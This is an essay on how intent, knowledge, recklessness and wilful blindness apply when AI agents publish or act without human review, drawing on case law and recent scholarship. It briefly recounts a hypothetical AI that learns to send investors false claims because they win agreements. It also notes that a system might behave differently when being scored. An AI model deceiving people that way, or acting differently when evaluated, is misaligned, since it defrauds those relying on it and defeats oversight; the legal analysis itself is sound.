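# Knowledge and intent in law when automated systems act without human review

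## Intent, knowledge and recklessness when nobody reads the output

Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or meant. To convict someone of perjury in England, for example, a prosecutor must prove that the witness knew a statement was false or believed it untrue. Lawyers call this requirement the mental element of a crime or civil claim; its older name in criminal law is *mens rea*. Courts developed these rules for people who write their own letters and place their own orders, and so can hardly avoid knowing what is in them.

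An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, such as answering customers or publishing web pages. The *operator* is the person or firm that runs the agent for its own purposes and decides what the agent may do. The *developer* builds the model or system. An *unreviewed output* is a text, image, payment or other act that the agent puts into effect before any person has seen it. A false statement in such an output can do as much harm as one in a letter, but a court will find that nobody knew of the statement when it took effect.

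*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission of England and Wales, considers a hypothetical company that lets an AI system handle all its correspondence with investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products bring in more agreements, and it sends them without human review. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to induce someone to enter an investment agreement by knowingly or recklessly making a false statement. The system cannot be prosecuted because it has no legal personality. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to show that it knew of a false statement, or that it was aware of the risk of one and unreasonably took that risk. The company knew that the system was making statements, but it did not know of any particular one. In the Law Commission's view, the company might not have been reckless either if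 it did not foresee the risk or thought it very unlikely. In that case, nobody would have committed the offence, even though investors had signed agreements because of false statements.

That doubt about recklessness seems too generous to the company. The same discussion paper describes AI models as routinely producing credible falsehoods, and a company that buys such a system can be expected to have heard of the problem. But it may honestly fail to foresee that the system will learn to make false statements because they increase sales.

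### The ladder of mental states

The usual starting point in the United States is section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, adopted in 1962 for state legislatures to copy or adapt. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), no other part of the Code has influenced American criminal law as much as its provisions on mental states. New Hampshire is one state that adopted them. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability*, a person is guilty of murder, a felony or a misdemeanor only if they acted purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently.

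Those four words describe descending levels of fault. A person acts *purposely* towards a result when it is their "conscious object" to cause it. This is intent in the everyday sense, and "intentionally" has the same meaning in the Code. A person acts *knowingly* when aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. Where the offence concerns an existing fact, such as the falsity of a statement, knowing means being aware of that fact. *Recklessness* is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Negligence* is failing to notice such a risk when one should have. Recklessness and criminal negligence both require a gross departure from proper conduct. Civil negligence is easier to prove because it requires only that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would. *Strict liability*, below all four levels, requires no proof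 of a mental state or carelessness. The Code's term is absolute liability, and section 2.05 allows it for minor violations and for offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it.

Suppose a man publishes a web page that wrongly calls a competitor insolvent. If he has seen the accounts and knows that the competitor is solvent, he knowingly publishes a falsehood. If he has heard a rumour, doubts it and publishes anyway, he is probably reckless. If he has confused two companies with similar names and never thought to check, he is at most negligent. In each case he knew what the page said, and the dispute is only about what he thought of it. An operator whose automated agent wrote and published the page had no thoughts about it, because he never read it.

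Under the Code, if a statute names one mental state without tying it to a particular element, that mental state normally applies to every element. A crime of "knowingly publishing a false statement" would therefore require knowledge of both the publishing and the falsity, so proof that an operator knew pages were going out would not be enough. If a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough but negligence is not. Proof of a higher mental state also establishes any lower one, so a prosecutor who can show purpose need not show recklessness separately.

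English and German law classify these mental states differently from the *Model Penal Code*. An English jury may find intent where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain, while the Code treats the same foresight as knowledge. The House of Lords settled the English rule in *R v Woollin* (1998). Since *R v G* (2003), English recklessness has meant being aware of a risk and unreasonably taking it, and the risk need not be substantial. German criminal law has no separate category of recklessness. Section 15 of the German Criminal Code limits punishment to intentional conduct unless a statute expressly covers negligence, but intent (*Vorsatz*) includes *Eventualvorsatz*, where a person sees a result as possible and accepts that it may happen. Someone who sees the same possibility but seriously trusts that it will not happen is only negligent. A German judge therefore has to decide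 what attitude the defendant took to the risk, while an American judge spends more time on how large the risk was and whether anything justified it.

### Knowing the error rate without knowing the error

*Actual knowledge* is what a person is aware of. *Constructive knowledge* is what a court treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person in the same position would have found it out. A shopkeeper who missed a manufacturer's public recall notice has no actual knowledge of the fault, but may well have constructive knowledge of it. Crimes that require knowledge generally require actual knowledge, extended to cover deliberate ignorance, where someone believes that a fact is probably true and takes steps to avoid confirming it.

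Negligence depends on constructive knowledge, meaning what a reasonable person would know, and this changes over time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this to people who use AI agents. An agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, so its user often cannot foresee the harmful one. But once it is common knowledge that agents insert security flaws or do their tasks unreliably, an ordinary person would foresee such harm. A user who then falls far below industry practice may even be reckless. It is surely already common knowledge that these systems make plain factual errors, since anyone who uses them regularly has seen such errors.

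The distinction between general and specific knowledge matters more when nobody reviews a system's output. *General knowledge* is knowing that the system produces some bad outputs, without knowing which. *Specific knowledge* is knowing that a particular output is false or unlawful.

Suppose a firm's AI agent posts 10,000 business profiles a month on a public website without human review. The firm knows from tests before launch that about 0.5% of the profiles are false. One profile wrongly says that a named trader is insolvent.

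The expected number of false pages is 10,000 × 0.005 = 50 a month. If the errors are independent of each other, the count will nearly always fall between 30 and 70, and the chance of a month with no false pages is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10²². On the third day of the month, after 919 profiles, the firm can be 99% sure that at least one page is false. Real errors tend to cluster, because one bad data source can spoil many pages. Clustering makes the monthly count vary more but leaves the average at 50. Yet any given page, including the trader's, has a 99.5% chance of being right.

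The firm is practically certain that it will publish some false profiles this month, but it has good reason to believe that the trader's profile is correct. Whether it "knows" depends on which of these propositions the rule concerns. Rules on false statements mostly concern the particular statement in the case, which makes it difficult for a prosecutor who must prove knowledge. Section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code* treats awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes otherwise. A 1 in 200 chance that the profile is false is not high, and the firm, if asked, would have said that the page was probably correct.

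Whether the firm was reckless is less clear. No set percentage makes a risk substantial, and a court must weigh the nature of the risk against the purpose of the conduct. A 1 in 200 chance of a wrong postcode is trivial, but the same chance of telling a trader's suppliers that he cannot pay them is much harder to justify, particularly if a cheap check against the insolvency register would have caught the mistake. The 0.5% rate covers false statements of every kind, so the chance of a false insolvency claim is lower. In Germany, the firm could argue that it trusted this particular page to be accurate, but it could hardly say the same of all its pages, having measured the error rate itself.

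This problem arose in US tort law long before AI. Under that law, a person intends a harm if they act with substantial certainty that it will follow. Read literally, this would mean that every large railway intends the deaths at its crossings, since it can predict roughly how many there will be. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the subject, therefore recommends confining the test to defendants who are substantially certain of harming a particular victim, or someone in a small group in a limited area. A trader who is one of 10,000 businesses does not fit that description. General knowledge is also not enough to make a defendant liable for helping someone else's wrong. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, cites *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the US Supreme Court required conscious and culpable participation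 in the wrong, not just knowledge that wrongdoers were using a service.

English law may be developing an intermediate standard of knowledge. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by a group of lawyers published in July 2026, covers harms that nobody caused deliberately. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *New statement on liability for AI harms*, describes how it treats deceit, the tort of inducing someone to act by a dishonest statement. A person is liable for an AI-generated statement only if they knew enough about its "parameters" and intended others to act on it, or if they were reckless about its truth. Knowing the parameters seems to be more than knowing an error rate and less than knowing the sentence. An operator that tells its agent to assure every customer that goods are in stock knows the substance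 of messages it has never read, whereas the profile firm has asked for statements about solvency and does not know what any of them contains. The Taskforce's statement is not law, but English judges adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

None of this makes 99.5% accuracy a defence to a negligence claim. In *Against the Odds*, the philosophers Helmreich and Pritchard (2021) discuss businesses so large that even a tiny risk per case is sure to injure someone. They imagine a bus company whose brakes fail in rare weather, on at most one ride in 10,000. Its researchers propose a free repair, but the board refuses to hear them. The risk per ride could be the same at a company that had tried everything, so the odds cannot show whether the company took care. Their argument is about what due care ought to mean,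 while US courts still tend to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Even by that measure, the firm's 50 false pages a month matter more than the low risk of error on each page.

### Where a person is still involved

Nobody at the firm saw the trader's page, but people made decisions before and after it appeared, and a court can examine what they knew at each point.

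During design, someone picks the model, the data sources and the tests. The Law Commission lists seven steps, from collecting data through training, fine-tuning and testing to monitoring in use, and a different company may carry out each. So the developer may know that its model confuses companies with similar names while the operator has never heard of the problem. Prosecutors sometimes look for recklessness at the design stage. Just Security recounts that Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. The prosecution's theory was that Ford's executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

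Next the operator chooses whether the agent can publish directly, only draft, or publish everything except certain kinds of statement. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal for tort law, raises the question of whether confirmation steps should apply at legally important moments, such as large payments or the publication of factual claims, as well as at technically risky ones. The profile firm could have held back every page containing the word "insolvent" and let the agent publish the rest. If a system offers a meaningful way to review outputs and the user knowingly switches to autonomous mode, *Acting with AI* treats the switch as a decision to relax control. That decision shows the user's state of mind at a specific time, but only about the absence of review, not about the trader.

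The instruction can provide more evidence of intent. "Find something damaging about our competitors" comes close to showing purpose, even if the person who wrote it never reads the result, whereas "Summarise the public register" suggests nothing improper. At launch, the firm has its test results and knows that the system will produce false pages, but an agent that runs for months will still be acting long after that. *Acting with AI* observes that a single permissions prompt at setup is of little use for agents like OpenClaw, which run on a schedule and act across several channels.

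Monitoring lets the operator learn what it did not know at launch, and it can also shift blame onto whoever was supposed to be watching. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company but charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

The trader then sends the firm a *notice*, a communication that alerts an operator to a particular unlawful output. This changes the firm's position more than anything before it. The firm now knows which page is in dispute and why. It does not yet know that the trader is right, but it can find out in a few minutes.

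The remaining decision is whether to keep the page up and the agent running. Earlier warnings can matter a great deal here, as they did in *People v. Knoller*, a California case about two dogs that killed a neighbour. The owner had seen or heard of about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs, and she kept walking them unmuzzled. The state's supreme court held that awareness of endangering another's life was enough for the implied malice that second-degree murder requires. False business profiles are far less serious, but complaints about them accumulate in the same way, and a firm that has received 30 can no longer claim to be surprised by the next false page.

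### Which areas of law require which mental state

Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that because AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, rules that depend on intention could shield their use from liability. They would instead hold the people who design, deploy and use AI to objective standards: reasonable care, strict liability, or a presumption that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do. Parts of private law already use such standards, but most of criminal law does not.

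| Body of law | Mental state required |
|---|---|
| Most US crimes | Knowledge of the facts that make the conduct criminal; for some offences, also knowledge that it is unlawful |
| Helping another person's crime (US) | Purpose that the crime should succeed |
| German crimes | Intent, including acceptance of a result foreseen as possible, unless the statute covers negligence |
| Deceit (England) | Knowledge that the statement is false, or recklessness about its truth, and intent that others act on it |
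| Negligence | None; lack of reasonable care is enough |
| Defamation | US public figures must prove actual malice (knowledge of falsity or serious doubt about truth), and private claimants usually negligence; in England, usually none |
| Safe harbours for hosts | In the EU, a host that knows of unlawful content and does not act promptly can lose protection; in the US, knowledge mostly does not matter |
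| Product liability | Usually none; the claimant proves a defect |
| Consumer law on misleading statements | Usually none |

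## Whose state of mind counts, and at what moment

When a rule requires knowledge or intent and nobody read the output, a court has to decide whose mind to examine. It can ask what the programmer or the company knew, or it can instead judge whether someone behaved reasonably. The date also matters, because an operator may later learn of a problem that nobody suspected when the program was new.

### The programmer

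The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned 13 trades that computer programs made overnight at about 250 times the market price. Quoine ran an online exchange where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers would have someone to trade with. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its market-making program to match. The program could no longer read prices on other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. Over the next six days the list of open orders to trade ether for bitcoin shrank.

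B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange through software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost single-handedly. The software calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the list. Boonen had foreseen that the list might one day be empty, so he gave the software a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high figure, then 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally 10. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

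On 19 April the thin list led Quoine's platform to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The platform automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which by then was B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin at the market rate, for about 3,093 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms made a filled order irreversible.

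Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Singapore courts can also set a contract aside under equity, a more flexible body of rules, if the other party should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably in relation to it. Either way, Quoine had to show what B2C2 knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

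Four of the five judges looked to Boonen's state of mind. His software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and it did only what he had programmed it to do, so its output could be traced back to him. The majority asked whether he wrote the program with actual or constructive knowledge that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and whether he was acting to take advantage of that mistake. He needed to foresee the type of mistake, but not the particular one.

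The majority also held that the relevant period runs from the programming to the moment the contract forms, so what the programmer or the person running the program learns in between counts. Someone who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it cannot rely on having been innocent when the code was written.

Boonen passed this test. He thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at the fallback price, and he chose it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He knew nothing of Quoine's password problem. When he saw the trades the next morning, he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the majority held that the email came too late to count and, if anything, showed his surprise. The majority also found that the customers had been mistaken about how the platform would work, not about a term of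 the contract. That finding was probably enough to defeat the common-law defence, so the ruling on the programmer's knowledge mattered mostly for the equitable one.

Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He thought the majority's test required Boonen either to foresee these particular trades, which was impossible, or to believe that every conceivable trade at 10 bitcoin would be a mistake. In an ordinary case the court looks at what each party knew about the market when they made the bargain, and Lord Mance saw no reason to drop that inquiry merely because the parties had used computers. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought, knowing what was happening. Boonen's email showed that such a trader would have recognised a breakdown, since Boonen himself had done so as soon as he saw the trades. Lord Mance would have allowed the customers to undo the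 trades, partly because nobody had argued that third parties had acquired rights in the meantime.

Lord Mance's approach gives the fairer result on these facts, but it depends on the error being glaring. Any trader can see that a price 250 times too high is wrong, but a false statement usually looks like a true one. If an employee of the firm that publishes 10,000 business profiles a month had read the page wrongly calling a trader insolvent, they would probably have approved it. Lord Mance's imaginary observer would catch mainly obvious errors, such as an insolvency dated to 1823.

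If a court applied the majority's test to false statements, it would rarely cover the firm either. The firm knows what type of error its system makes, but the "only ever" standard is hard to meet when 99.5% of the pages are right. The result would be different if a programmer had written a fallback like Boonen's that printed "insolvent" whenever the public register failed to respond. Every statement the fallback produced would be a guess, and the programmer would have known that when he wrote the code. US courts have inferred criminal intent from a program's design in much the same way.

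### Programs that learn

The majority's reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic. The trial judge had expected the law to develop once a computer could be said to have "a mind of its own". Most AI agents run on language models, which developers train on large amounts of text instead of writing out rules for each situation.

The court's description of deterministic software combines two properties, that its output is repeatable and that a person chose the rule behind that output. A language model can come close to the first. With the random element in its word choice switched off, the same version will usually give the same answer to the same question. But only the second property justifies looking into the programmer's mind. Boonen typed the number 10, whereas nobody at the developer typed a rule that would make the profile agent call this trader insolvent. The developer's staff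 chose training data and a training method, and the statement came from billions of numerical settings that no one had set by hand.

A court that asked only what the programmers of a trained model knew would nearly always conclude that they knew nothing relevant. Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, two academics whose criticism the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted, warned against a rule that made anyone who trades by algorithm immune from the law of mistake. Considering the programmer's knowledge avoided that outcome for Boonen's software, but would largely produce it for a trained model.

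It is also harder to attribute a programmer's knowledge to a company when the programmer works for someone else. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was easy to treat his knowledge as the company's. The profile firm rents its model from a developer whose engineers do not work for the firm, and ordinary rules of attribution give no reason to treat what they know about the model's faults as the firm's knowledge.

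The period of time the ruling considers is the part that applies best to AI agents. An agent's operator writes its instructions, picks its data sources and decides what it does when a source fails, often as deliberately as Boonen set the fallback price. Because the majority also considered the knowledge of the person running the program, whatever the operator learns while the agent is working counts too. For an agent that runs for months, that knowledge will often matter more than anything its makers knew.

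In United States contract law, the programmer's state of mind matters less, at least to whether a contract exists. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, provides that two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did or the terms they agreed. Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version and conclude that a person whose AI agent makes a contract cannot object that they did not know what it was doing. Gervais and Nay write in *The Phantom Agent* that the intent to be bound comes from the decision to use the system for making deals. The Act's drafters assumed that an electronic agent would stay within its preset programming, but in their commentary they invited courts to read the definition of "electronic agent" more broadly if programs began to act autonomously.

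Section 14 would bind the profile firm if its agent bought a data subscription overnight. It would leave ordinary contract law to settle whether the firm knew that the seller had mispriced the subscription. It also does not help the trader, who never made a contract with the firm.

### The organisation

Most operators are companies, and a company has no mind apart from the people in it. English criminal law traditionally looked for the company's "directing mind and will", which usually meant its board and the few people to whom the board had delegated its powers. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price, ran out of the cheaper packs and charged a customer the full price. The store manager had failed to check the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault lay with "another person". The House of Lords held that the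 manager of one shop among hundreds was not part of the company's directing mind. He therefore counted as "another person", and Tesco escaped conviction. The rule favours large companies because the people in them who know the details are seldom on the board.

Parliament relaxed the identification doctrine in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty of an economic crime such as fraud if a senior manager commits the crime while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running a substantial part of the business, or in deciding how to run it. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends this rule to all offences.

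At the profile firm, the head of publishing would probably count as a senior manager, though not as the directing mind. If she ordered the agent to invent insolvencies, the firm would be guilty along with her. But under the new rule the firm is guilty only if a senior manager is, and she may not be if she knew the error rate but nothing about the trader.

US federal law can hold a company criminally liable through employees further down the hierarchy. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) recounts how the Supreme Court in *New York Central* (1909) extended to criminal law the rule that an employer is liable for what employees do within the scope of their employment. The employee can be quite junior, provided that he meant at least partly to benefit the company. The *Model Penal Code* is stricter and for most serious crimes requires the board or a high-level manager to have authorised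 or recklessly tolerated the conduct. A prosecutor cannot simply substitute an AI agent for the employee under either rule. The American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law takes the position that a computer program cannot be a legal agent, because a legal agent must be a person.

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty, but the combined knowledge of several employees would be enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew, and the appeal court approved. If one employee knew about the reporting duty and another knew about the withdrawals, the bank knew both. The court reasoned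 that companies divide knowledge among departments and should not escape liability by doing so.

Suppose an engineer at the profile firm knows that one data source mixes up companies with the same name, while a salesman knows that the trader shares a name with a firm that went bankrupt. Neither has reason to think the page is false. Their combined knowledge comes close to specific knowledge of the error. But if the warning about the data source appears only in the agent's log, no employee knows about the flaw, so a court has no such knowledge to add to the salesman's.

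Collective knowledge also has a serious weakness in that it can make a company guilty when nobody in it did anything dishonest. For that reason, a federal appeals court in Washington refused in 2010 to let the government use it to prove that a contractor had knowingly submitted false claims. A company whose employees each innocently knew part of the facts may have been badly organised without meaning to deceive anyone.

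The Australian law professor Elise Bant (2025) argues in *Rethinking Corporate Groups* that a company's systems, policies and practices both reveal and constitute its state of mind, so a court need not look for an individual who held it. A system exists for some purpose, so a company that adopts one intends the conduct it produces. A court examines the system to decide separately whether the company also intended a particular result. The company also knows whatever features the system needs to work. If it claims that something went wrong by accident, it has to prove it.

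Bant illustrates this with a cook who follows a cake recipe. The cook intends to make a cake, whether they beat the eggs by hand or use a machine. If the cook keeps producing pancakes while claiming to follow the cake recipe, an observer will conclude that the cook wants pancakes. One bad result may be a mistake, but that excuse gets weaker every time the cook changes nothing. For the same reason, Bant gives weight to missing steps, default settings and how a company responds to harm. Automated tools fit this account because they are part of how the company does things. Bant does not regard the code as having its own intentions.

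Two judges drew on this idea in the High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024). A college offered courses that students paid for with government loans. It knew that some people became enrolled unwittingly or were unsuited to the courses, but it still removed safeguards against this from its enrolment process. It could then claim fees from the government for anyone still enrolled on a certain date. The court upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that Blake Wills, the parent company's chief operating officer, was also liable. According to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, a manager in his position must know the facts that make the conduct unconscionable but need not have thought of it as unconscionable.

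Justice Gordon wrote that corporations "think" and act through systems. Justice Edelman agreed that a court could find a company's intention in its systems, but he described systems that senior people had authorised. Bant objects that requiring such authorisation would let executives deny knowledge of practices that everyone below them followed. Bant also accepts that the court's endorsement was partial, since only two of the seven judges expressly adopted the approach, in a case about a statute on unconscionable conduct. It is not yet clear whether courts will use it where a crime requires knowledge of a particular falsehood.

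On Bant's approach, the profile firm's first false page looks like a mistake, because the firm built its system to publish accurate profiles. After a year of 50 false pages a month and no change to the system, the excuse of mistake is much weaker. It is weaker still if the firm removed a check against the insolvency register to save money, as the college removed its safeguards.

The answer, however, depends on how broadly a court describes the system. The same system can accurately be described as "publishing business profiles", which sounds innocent, or as "publishing insolvency claims without checking them", which does not. Every large publisher also tolerates some errors without intending them, just as a railway can predict deaths at its crossings without intending them. Bant's method seems strongest where the company profits from the error, as the college did from its unwitting students.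 The profile firm gains nothing from calling a solvent trader insolvent, except perhaps the money it saves by not checking.

### Judging conduct instead

The law already applies objective standards in two ways. It can ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they actually thought, or it can set a standard of behaviour and ignore their thoughts. Ayres and Balkin want to apply both to AI, so that the people who design and use a program would have to act reasonably even where a human acting alone would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose. Where the law already demands more, as it does of trustees and other fiduciaries, the higher standard would stay.

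Ayres and Balkin's argument rests on why some legal rules require proof of a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for threats must prove that the speaker had some awareness that the statements were threatening. Without that requirement, people might censor themselves for fear of misjudging what the law allows. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They add that replacing a human agent with an AI one should not lower anyone's duty of care.

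This would make the case against the profile firm much simpler, because the trader's lawyer would not have to prove that anyone doubted the page. He would ask why the firm had not checked the insolvency register, and what the check would have cost. The developer would face similar questions about its training data, testing and filters. A user who wrote a prompt to obtain damaging claims about a public figure, whether true or not, would count as having acted with actual malice.

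But the firm pays the damages, and if it has to defend the reasonableness of every automated page, it may stop reporting insolvencies altogether, including the real ones that suppliers need to know about. Ayres and Balkin consider readers' interests and reply that the law does not protect a malicious libel just because someone might want to read it. That does not answer the worry that the firm will withhold accurate pages too.

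The proposal to replace knowledge with reasonableness is much more convincing for compensation than for punishment. If it applied to a crime of knowingly publishing falsehoods, the head of publishing could go to prison for carelessness, while an employee who typed the same page just as carelessly would have committed no crime.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects more generally that laws written for a new technology tend to be brittle and to displace long-standing principles. That objection applies less to reasonable care, one of the oldest standards in private law, than to rules that would create a special kind of intent for machines.

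### Reading intention from what the system does

Gervais and Nay think that Ayres and Balkin give up on intention too early. In their view, legal intent has always been a tool for allocating responsibility. Courts infer it from conduct, and they enforce contracts against people who privately meant something else. So a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the people behind the system. They propose five factors:

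- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky the setting is, or how vulnerable the people affected

To test persistence, Gervais and Nay gave AI agents tasks in which one thing after another failed. No agent drifted from its goal in 50 trials, even when it gave up on carrying out the task. Some agents switched programming languages or wrote cryptographic code by hand, though their instructions suggested neither.

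All five factors could point towards intention in the profile agent's case. It chooses its own sources and wording, it tries again when a website is down, readers rely on the profiles, nobody can explain why it confused the two companies, and mistakes about credit are expensive. But these facts mostly show that the agent was persistently trying to publish a profile. They do not show that it was trying to publish a false one, and the trader's complaint is about the falsity. The factors would give much the same result for an agent that persistently tries to publish an accurate profile and gets it wrong as for one that lies.

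Two of the factors have little to do with intention. A system may be impossible to explain because it is malfunctioning, and a risky setting is a good reason to demand more care whatever the system's goal. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw adverse inferences against a company that cannot explain a system it controls. That is a sensible rule of evidence, but it does not require the concept of machine intention.

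They reject the complaint that their approach turns AI systems into legal persons under another name. Legal personhood applies in every area of law, while a finding that a system acted intentionally could apply in tort but not in criminal law. The human principal stays liable, and the system acquires no rights. Their approach would also stop each company in the chain from blaming the system's autonomy, a defence that California has already barred.

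Mukherjee and Chang make a more modest proposal, "operational agency", which is a way of organising evidence after harm has occurred. A court would use the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its predictive processing as a proxy for foresight, and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. It would then draw a graph of what the developer, anyone who adapted the model, the operator and the user each influenced, and use it to divide the blame.

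In the trader's case, the safety architecture would be the most useful of these, because a missing register check is a fact about the firm's choices that anyone can verify. The evidence of foresight is harder to use. Suppose the agent logged that two companies shared the trader's name and that the match was uncertain, then published the page anyway. No person was aware of the risk, although the system had recorded it. Mukherjee and Chang want to examine the human decisions behind the system, and the log does show that someone allowed publication despite an uncertain match. But to find that the firm itself foresaw this error, a court would need a rule that treats the contents of a log as the firm's knowledge, and the graph cannot provide one.

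Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, try to measure how far a system behaves as if it had intentions. They score its purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence from 0 to 4 each, and use the average as a guide to how much supervision the system needs. They estimate that a contract-drafting system with limited oversight would score about 3, the start of the second-highest band, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

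Using the average as proof of intent in court would be a mistake. A system that scored 0 on foresight and 4 on each of the other four measures would average 3.2, putting it in the same band as the contract drafter. Yet in a recklessness case, the court needs to know about foresight. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the test and that a system might behave differently when it is being scored.

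All of these approaches assume that a court can find someone to hold responsible. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan questions this in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has given legal personality to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always with human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute or replace. AI agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in that position. The profile firm has a name and an address, so the trader knows whom to sue. If an unknown person had set up the same agent under a false name, the trader could have a strong claim under any of these theories but no one to sue.

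## When choosing not to look counts as knowing

If a rule requires knowledge, a firm has a reason not to find out what its AI agent publishes. Courts have long dealt with the same problem in smuggling cases. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a hidden compartment of the car. He admitted noticing the compartment but said he did not know what was in it. The appeal court upheld his conviction for crimes that required knowledge, because he could have looked and had chosen not to. Lawyers call this choice *deliberate ignorance* or *wilful blindness*.

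### Belief and avoidance

The US Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). SEB held a US patent on a deep fryer that stays cool to the touch. A competitor, Sunbeam, asked the Hong Kong manufacturer Pentalpha to supply it with fryers. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment* recounts that Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything but its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then asked an American patent attorney whether it could sell its fryer, without telling him it was a copy. SEB sued Pentalpha and its parent company for inducing others to infringe the patent, a claim that requires knowledge of the infringement.

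A lower court had accepted deliberate indifference to a known risk that a patent existed as enough. The Supreme Court thought this too loose and, according to the legal news site Mondaq, criticised the lower court for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowing. Under the test in FindLaw's copy of the ruling, a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha still lost, because its silence towards its own attorney was hard to explain except as a way to deny knowledge later. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, objected that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had no good reason to substitute one for the other.

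Although *Global-Tech* was a civil case, the Court took the test from criminal law, as Rantanen (2011) noted on the patent blog Patently-O. The *Model Penal Code*'s "high probability" rule, section 2.02(7), is stricter on defendants in one respect, because it applies even if they took no step to avoid the truth. A man who thinks that his suitcase probably contains drugs and simply carries it through customs has knowledge under the Code. Under *Global-Tech*, a prosecutor would also have to show that he took some step to avoid finding out.

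English courts reach a similar result in a different way. In *Westminster City Council v Croyalgrange* (1986), a case about an unlicensed sex shop, the House of Lords said that a court may infer knowledge if the defendant shut his eyes to the obvious, or suspected the truth and did not ask because he did not want his suspicion confirmed. *The Star Sea* (2001) shows the limits of blind-eye knowledge. A ship burned after its master failed to use the fire-extinguishing system properly, and the insurers argued that the owners had turned a blind eye to his incompetence. Other ships under the same management had already had serious fires, but the Lords found no blind-eye knowledge. Lord Scott said that the suspicion had to be "firmly grounded and targeted on specific facts", and gross negligence about safety in general was not enough.

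Suppose an editor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a page is false and publishes it without checking. She may be reckless, but she is not wilfully blind, because she believes the page is probably true. If it never occurred to her that the page might be false, she is at most negligent. If she thinks the page is probably false and tells her assistant not to show her the register entry that would confirm whether it is, a court can treat her as knowing it is false.

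### When an average hides a bad category

The profile firm does not meet the *Global-Tech* test merely because it knows that 0.5% of its pages are false. Even if it refused to read its own pages all year, it would not be wilfully blind about the trader's page, because it had good reason to think that page was right. A Georgia court took much the same view of known error rates in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation case.

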